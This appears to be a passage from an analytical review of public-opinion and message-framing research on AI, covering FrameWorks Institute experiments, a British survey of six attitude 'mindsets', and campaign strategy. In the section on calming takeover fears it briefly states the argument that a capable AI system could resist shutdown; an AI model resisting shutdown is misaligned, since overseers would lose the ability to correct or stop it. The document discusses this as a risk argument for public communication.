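4. People put AI's harms down to glitches or to money. They expect the rich to buy the best AI and the poor to get a machine instead of a nurse, but they do not see how an algorithm trained on past arrests can repeat past discrimination.
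5. People think that rules are for stopping "bad actors". They compare AI to a spoon or a hammer and blame whoever misuses it.

Robots taking over the world are part of the third habit. They came to mind less readily than Alexa and Fitbit, which fits Pew's later finding that far more Americans first associate AI with chatbots than with robots.

The fifth habit is almost exactly the tool picture. The interviewees also assumed that the technology industry meant well and could largely regulate itself. In 2026 polls, by contrast, three quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The 25 interviewees were too few to represent the country, and they were interviewed before ChatGPT existed. Even so, the institute's 2026 advice still describes the public as blaming individual users and not the companies. Campaigners who follow it may be trying to correct a belief that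 many people no longer hold.

### What the American messages changed

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports the follow-up, which tested messages meant to help people see AI as a product of human decisions that reproduces the injustices of the society around it. The institute tested them on 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024, using 100 short interviews, a pilot survey, six group sessions and three survey experiments. The experiments included 7,867 of these people, who each read a short message for at least 30 seconds, or nothing if they were in a control group, and then rated statements about AI.

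The table shows the effects that the FrameWorks Institute published in its methods supplement. The institute converted the answers to scales from 0 to 100, so the changes are probably points on those scales, although the graphs label them as percentages.

| Message | Belief | Change against control group |
|---|---|---|
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.2 and −3.0 |
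| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | Biased AI causes harm (two measures) | +2.8 to +7.2 |
| People work on AI at every stage (two versions) | AI does not need humans | −4.4 and −6.2 |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0 |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6 |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8 |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5 |

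These effects are modest, like those in the experiments on crime metaphors. The third survey had 3,379 people in 15 groups, about 225 in each. If answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, a gap of 6.5 points would have a standard error of 1.9 points and equal a d of about 0.33. Gaps of 3 or 4 points are then close to what chance can produce, and the institute describes the amplifier's effect on beliefs about harm as marginal. The institute tested 32 messages against at least five sets of questions, which makes at least 160 comparisons. About eight would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, and the supplement has no mention of a correction for this.

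The echo metaphor had a significant effect only when the message also mentioned power. A one-sentence definition of AI did not teach people that AI can be biased. The institute also tried comparing AI to steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score and a rigged game, but recommends none of these comparisons. It published no scores for most of the messages it dropped, so they may have had no effect or a smaller one.

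The surveys also measured support for up to ten policies, such as letting citizens sue over harm from AI products and creating a federal commission to regulate AI. The published results include no effect of any message on that support. In interviews, people who had read about amplified bias or concentrated power did suggest more government regulation. But several messages ended with a demand for rights over data or for AI that serves the public, so some interviewees may have been repeating what they had just read.

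### Calming the fear of a takeover

One message defines AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and says that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In interviews and group sessions, some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. The FrameWorks Institute reports that the message seemed to reassure them, and that the conversation then moved to what people could do with the technology.

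The institute counts this as a success because it considers takeover "fantastical" and wants people to concentrate on discrimination. A researcher who worries about misalignment would count it as a failure, because the argument that a capable system will resist shutdown does not depend on consciousness. The message removes the fear of takeover without addressing the best reason for it. The result also shows that these participants think of a machine that takes over as one with a mind. A campaigner who wanted to warn them about misalignment would first have to convince them that a machine without a mind could take over.

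The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, advises them not to present bias as rare or accidental, or to dwell on the prejudice of individual programmers. The institute acknowledges that telling people AI only processes data may lead them to conclude that it is objective and free of error, so it advises campaigners to add that humans choose the data.

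### Six British mindsets

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) presents the full version of the British study whose focus groups complained about billionaires. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for it in November and December 2025, and 48 people joined five focus groups in April 2026. Stone used latent class analysis, a statistical method for grouping people who answer many questions in similar ways, and settled on six mindsets. The table comes from the online edition, Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, and includes each group's view on whether the National Health Service (NHS) should share anonymised patient data with researchers and companies.

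| Mindset | Share of adults (%) | Have used AI (%) | Concerned about AI (%) | Share NHS data (%) | Do not share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16 | 81 | 27 | 71 | 24 |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13 | 83 | 46 | 46 | 42 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16 | 82 | 81 | 42 | 50 |
| Uncertain Middle | 11 | 44 | 62 | 22 | 50 |
| Alarmed Populists | 20 | 52 | 97 | 23 | 69 |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24 | 31 | 83 | 40 | 47 |

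The first three groups use AI about equally, but 27 percent of one and 81 percent of another are concerned about it, so using a chatbot evidently doesn't determine what someone thinks of AI.

Stone writes that each mindset has its own "red lines", and the survey answers suggest where some of them lie. Alarmed Populists object most strongly to companies using their health records. Stone expects that if the government fails to protect them, they will call for a ban instead of regulation. Hopeful Regulators want both strict rules and the benefits of AI, and would probably abandon a campaign that sounded like "stop AI". Pragmatic Sceptics, the best educated group, would reject reassurance without a detailed proposal behind it. Market Optimists are the only group with a majority (54 percent) who think AI is moving at about the right speed, so a pause would probably cross their red line, although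 they too want stronger government powers. The Uncertain Middle often have no opinion, and Disengaged Traditionalists seem unlikely to draw a line until AI visibly affects their lives. The survey asked about health data and speed, but the other red lines are judgements about the groups.

The decision to use six mindsets was also partly the researchers' choice. The British researchers kept the set from an earlier study in California but split one group in two. The mindsets are defined by attitudes to AI, so it is unsurprising that they predict views on policy better than age or education does.

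### Metaphors by mindset

In the same survey, the researchers asked people to explain AI to a friend and coded the metaphors in 2,758 answers. The most common metaphors compared AI to a brain or body (24 percent) and to a machine (22 percent). Eleven percent used the language of myth or science fiction, and 8 percent called AI fake. Market Optimists favoured machine metaphors (31 percent), Alarmed Populists used mythical language most often (18 percent), and Disengaged Traditionalists were the most likely to call AI fake (15 percent).

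This is a rare case of researchers collecting metaphors and policy preferences from the same people. The group most inclined to see AI as a machine and the group most inclined to see it as a monster both want stronger government powers over it, which suggests that the metaphor affects how strongly people want regulation more than whether they want it. Diffusion reports the metaphors only by mindset, voting intention and demographic group, but anyone with the data could compare the policy views of individuals who described a machine, a monster or a fake. Its claim that Alarmed Populists "live in a mythical world" is overstated, since more than four in five of them used no mythical metaphor.

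Politicians, officials and company executives use different metaphors for AI than the public does. In a smaller collection of 465 examples from speeches, hearings and similar sources, about 19 percent described AI as a journey, compared with 2 percent of the public's examples. None of their examples described AI in terms of who holds power over whom, while about 8 percent of the public's did.

### Rating messages second by second

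The researchers played recordings of five policy messages to everyone in the survey. Listeners rated how persuasive each message was by moving a slider between 0 and 100. The slider started at 50, and they had to move it at least every two seconds. They then gave each message a considered rating. The table shows the national average on the slider after ten seconds, the average considered rating, and the considered rating from Alarmed Populists.

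| Message | Slider after 10 seconds | Considered rating | Alarmed Populists' considered rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies must get creators' consent and pay them | 61.8 | 75.4 | 84 |
| An independent regulator can test AI and switch it off | 61.4 | 72.7 | 79 |
| Workers and unions get a say | 61.9 | 72.2 | 79 |
| Keep AI under human control in the long term | 53.9 | above 67.1 | 77 |
| Light rules make Britain a leader in trusted AI | 62.5 | 67.1 | 61 |

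The average rose fastest when the message about creators described using their work without consent as "robbery", gaining 11.6 points in eight seconds. The regulator message narrowed the gap between the mindsets the most. As the speaker described the regulator's powers, every group rose by 11 to 18 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7.

The researchers conclude that the best messages name specific people or organisations, a concrete harm and a remedy, and they call this the strongest predictor of success. Five messages can't establish that, because they also differed in topic, wording and what the speaker demanded. The speaker in the message about workers blames "global corporations", yet that message scored slightly below the regulator message, which relies on a remedy rather than on blaming someone.

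The researchers also interpret the slider inconsistently. When the workers' message described corporations replacing British staff, two groups' scores fell below 50, and the researchers say the passage was working as intended because listeners disapproved of the corporations. But they took low scores for the message about long-term control as a failure to persuade, although listeners might also have moved the slider down because the idea of runaway AI alarmed them.

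The long-term message did badly in the opening seconds, but Alarmed Populists later rated it almost as highly as the regulator message. Some people in the focus groups rejected the idea outright. Kirstie compared it to the panic about computers failing in the year 2000, and Freya said that people could pull the plug. Yet in another part of the survey, two arguments for regulation, one about wealth and one about takeover, each easily beat a case for innovation. The takeover argument did slightly better among the most populist groups, so fear of a takeover evidently appeals to some of the same people who resent the rich.

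### Should a message name the culprit?

The two projects seem to disagree about how to portray companies. The FrameWorks Institute describes its advice as "moving away from narratives centered on corporate interests and inevitable harms". Diffusion recommends a message that casts a handful of American technology billionaires as the villains.

Most of the conflict disappears on a close reading. The FrameWorks Institute tells campaigners to name the power dynamics of AI, and its example begins "A handful of powerful companies in our society have control". Its only successful echo message was about power. The phrase about corporate interests appears in a summary and may refer to stories companies tell about AI, or to stories in which the public can only watch.

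The projects also measured different outcomes. FrameWorks compared readers' beliefs about bias with those of a control group, while Diffusion asked listeners how persuasive a message was and had no control group for the five recordings. A message can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. The test of ten risk arguments found that people may rate an argument highly without changing their minds. Neither project published the effect of its messages on support for a particular law.

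A smaller disagreement remains over how much messages should focus on the people behind AI. FrameWorks thinks that Americans are too quick to blame bad individuals and so miss the need to change the system. A message about greedy billionaires might encourage that habit, because replacing the billionaires would seem to solve the problem. Diffusion argues that people give up when they hear about "AI" doing things with nobody behind it. It bases this partly on the focus groups, where talk of "the rich and powerful" tended to lead to demands for action and talk of machines "outrunning us" tended to lead to dread. Of the 48 participants, 13 mostly believed that institutions could still act, 9 mostly did not, and 26 were mixed. The same researcher sorted the participants and traced their arguments, with an AI system as a check. Resignation may also lead people to talk about machines, rather than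 the reverse.

FrameWorks had a chance to test this in its third experiment, where one message blamed a "rigged" system run by the rich and another blamed big corporations. The institute recommends neither message and published no results for them. A better experiment would give people the same message with billionaires, companies or nobody as the culprit, then ask their views on specific laws.

Diffusion ran one randomised experiment on the effect of naming another country, although the subject was national independence. It asked a third of its sample how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI, and 53 percent said extremely or very important. That share was 63 percent when the question added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" and 55 percent when it added "before China does". Each group had more than 900 people, so the ten-point difference is about four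 standard errors and almost certainly real, while the two-point difference could easily be chance.

Diffusion also claims that naming the wrong rival "backfires", because mentioning China lowered the figure by 8 points among people who had voted Green in 2024. About 6 percent of the sample had voted Green, so only roughly 55 of them saw each version of the question. The fall is smaller than one standard error, so it is not evidence of a backlash. The experiment also measured enthusiasm for building AI in Britain, and someone persuaded by the American version may want fewer rules on British companies.

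### Starting with everyday harms

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach and colleagues, makes the broadest case for campaigning on everyday harms instead of catastrophic risks. Their message test ranked jobs first and existential risk last, and they argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Using survey data from five countries, they identify two groups, which they call Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians, as especially receptive and more likely to take civic action. They expect that people who mobilise over everyday harms will make AI a more important political issue, and that politicians will then face demand for measures that also reduce the larger risks.

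The last step is the weakest, because people who organise over jobs will probably demand retraining, unemployment benefits or a tax on AI profits, and none of these would stop a company from building a system that it cannot control. The strategy might still work if worried voters also supported a regulator with broad powers, and Diffusion's regulator message did well in every mindset group that follows AI closely. A better test would follow people who had heard only about jobs and measure whether they came to support safety testing more than a control group did.

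Diffusion draws a similar lesson about examples but warns against letting one everyday harm crowd out the others. Its author thinks that if protecting children becomes the only acceptable reason to regulate AI, companies will only have to add age checks and content filters. Campaigners who focus on catastrophe could object to a narrow focus on jobs for the same reason.

### How long the effects last, and who measured them

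None of these projects reported asking people again later. FrameWorks asked its questions right after the reading, while Diffusion gave listeners some time to reflect on each message before collecting their considered ratings. Some of the change may not last. Kempton's interviewee Bill forgot the experts' theory of the thermostat within seven months. People also get more new material about AI than about thermostats, because news and chatbots supply it every day. Researchers could cheaply measure how much of the change lasts by asking the same people the same questions a month later, as Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did in their study of drones.

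FrameWorks' main surveys are also old. The FrameWorks Institute dates them to between July 2022 and March 2023, but it also says that group sessions in August 2023 helped to shape them, so they probably took place a year later than stated. Either way, the people who answered them had far less experience of AI than the people who will hear the messages now.

Both projects come from organisations that want more regulation. The MacArthur Foundation supported the FrameWorks interviews and describes the recommendations as a way to increase support for "needed policies". Stone writes that philanthropy paid for the British study and that no funder influenced the findings. The study's campaign page, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, lists the Minderoo Foundation as a partner.

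Research by a group with an interest in the outcome can still be accurate, and FrameWorks published the weak score of its own echo metaphor and the drawback of its preferred definition. But the people who choose the messages can bias a comparison without altering any data. Diffusion favours messages built around values, a villain and a vision, and it wrote four of its five that way. The fifth, which made the case for innovation, named no one and offered no concrete harm. It came last, but a company's own publicists would probably have written a stronger version.

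The wording of questions matters in the same way. The 85 percent of Britons who wanted stronger AI laws chose laws to make AI "safe and secure" over a statement that began "We should trust companies to innovate responsibly". Someone who distrusted companies but also doubted that new laws would help had no fitting answer except "unsure".

Campaigns can also overstate survey results. The Diffusion campaign page describes the 63.5 percent who preferred reining in billionaires to supporting business as wanting to rein in "the US tech billionaires behind AI", but the survey question mentioned neither America nor AI.
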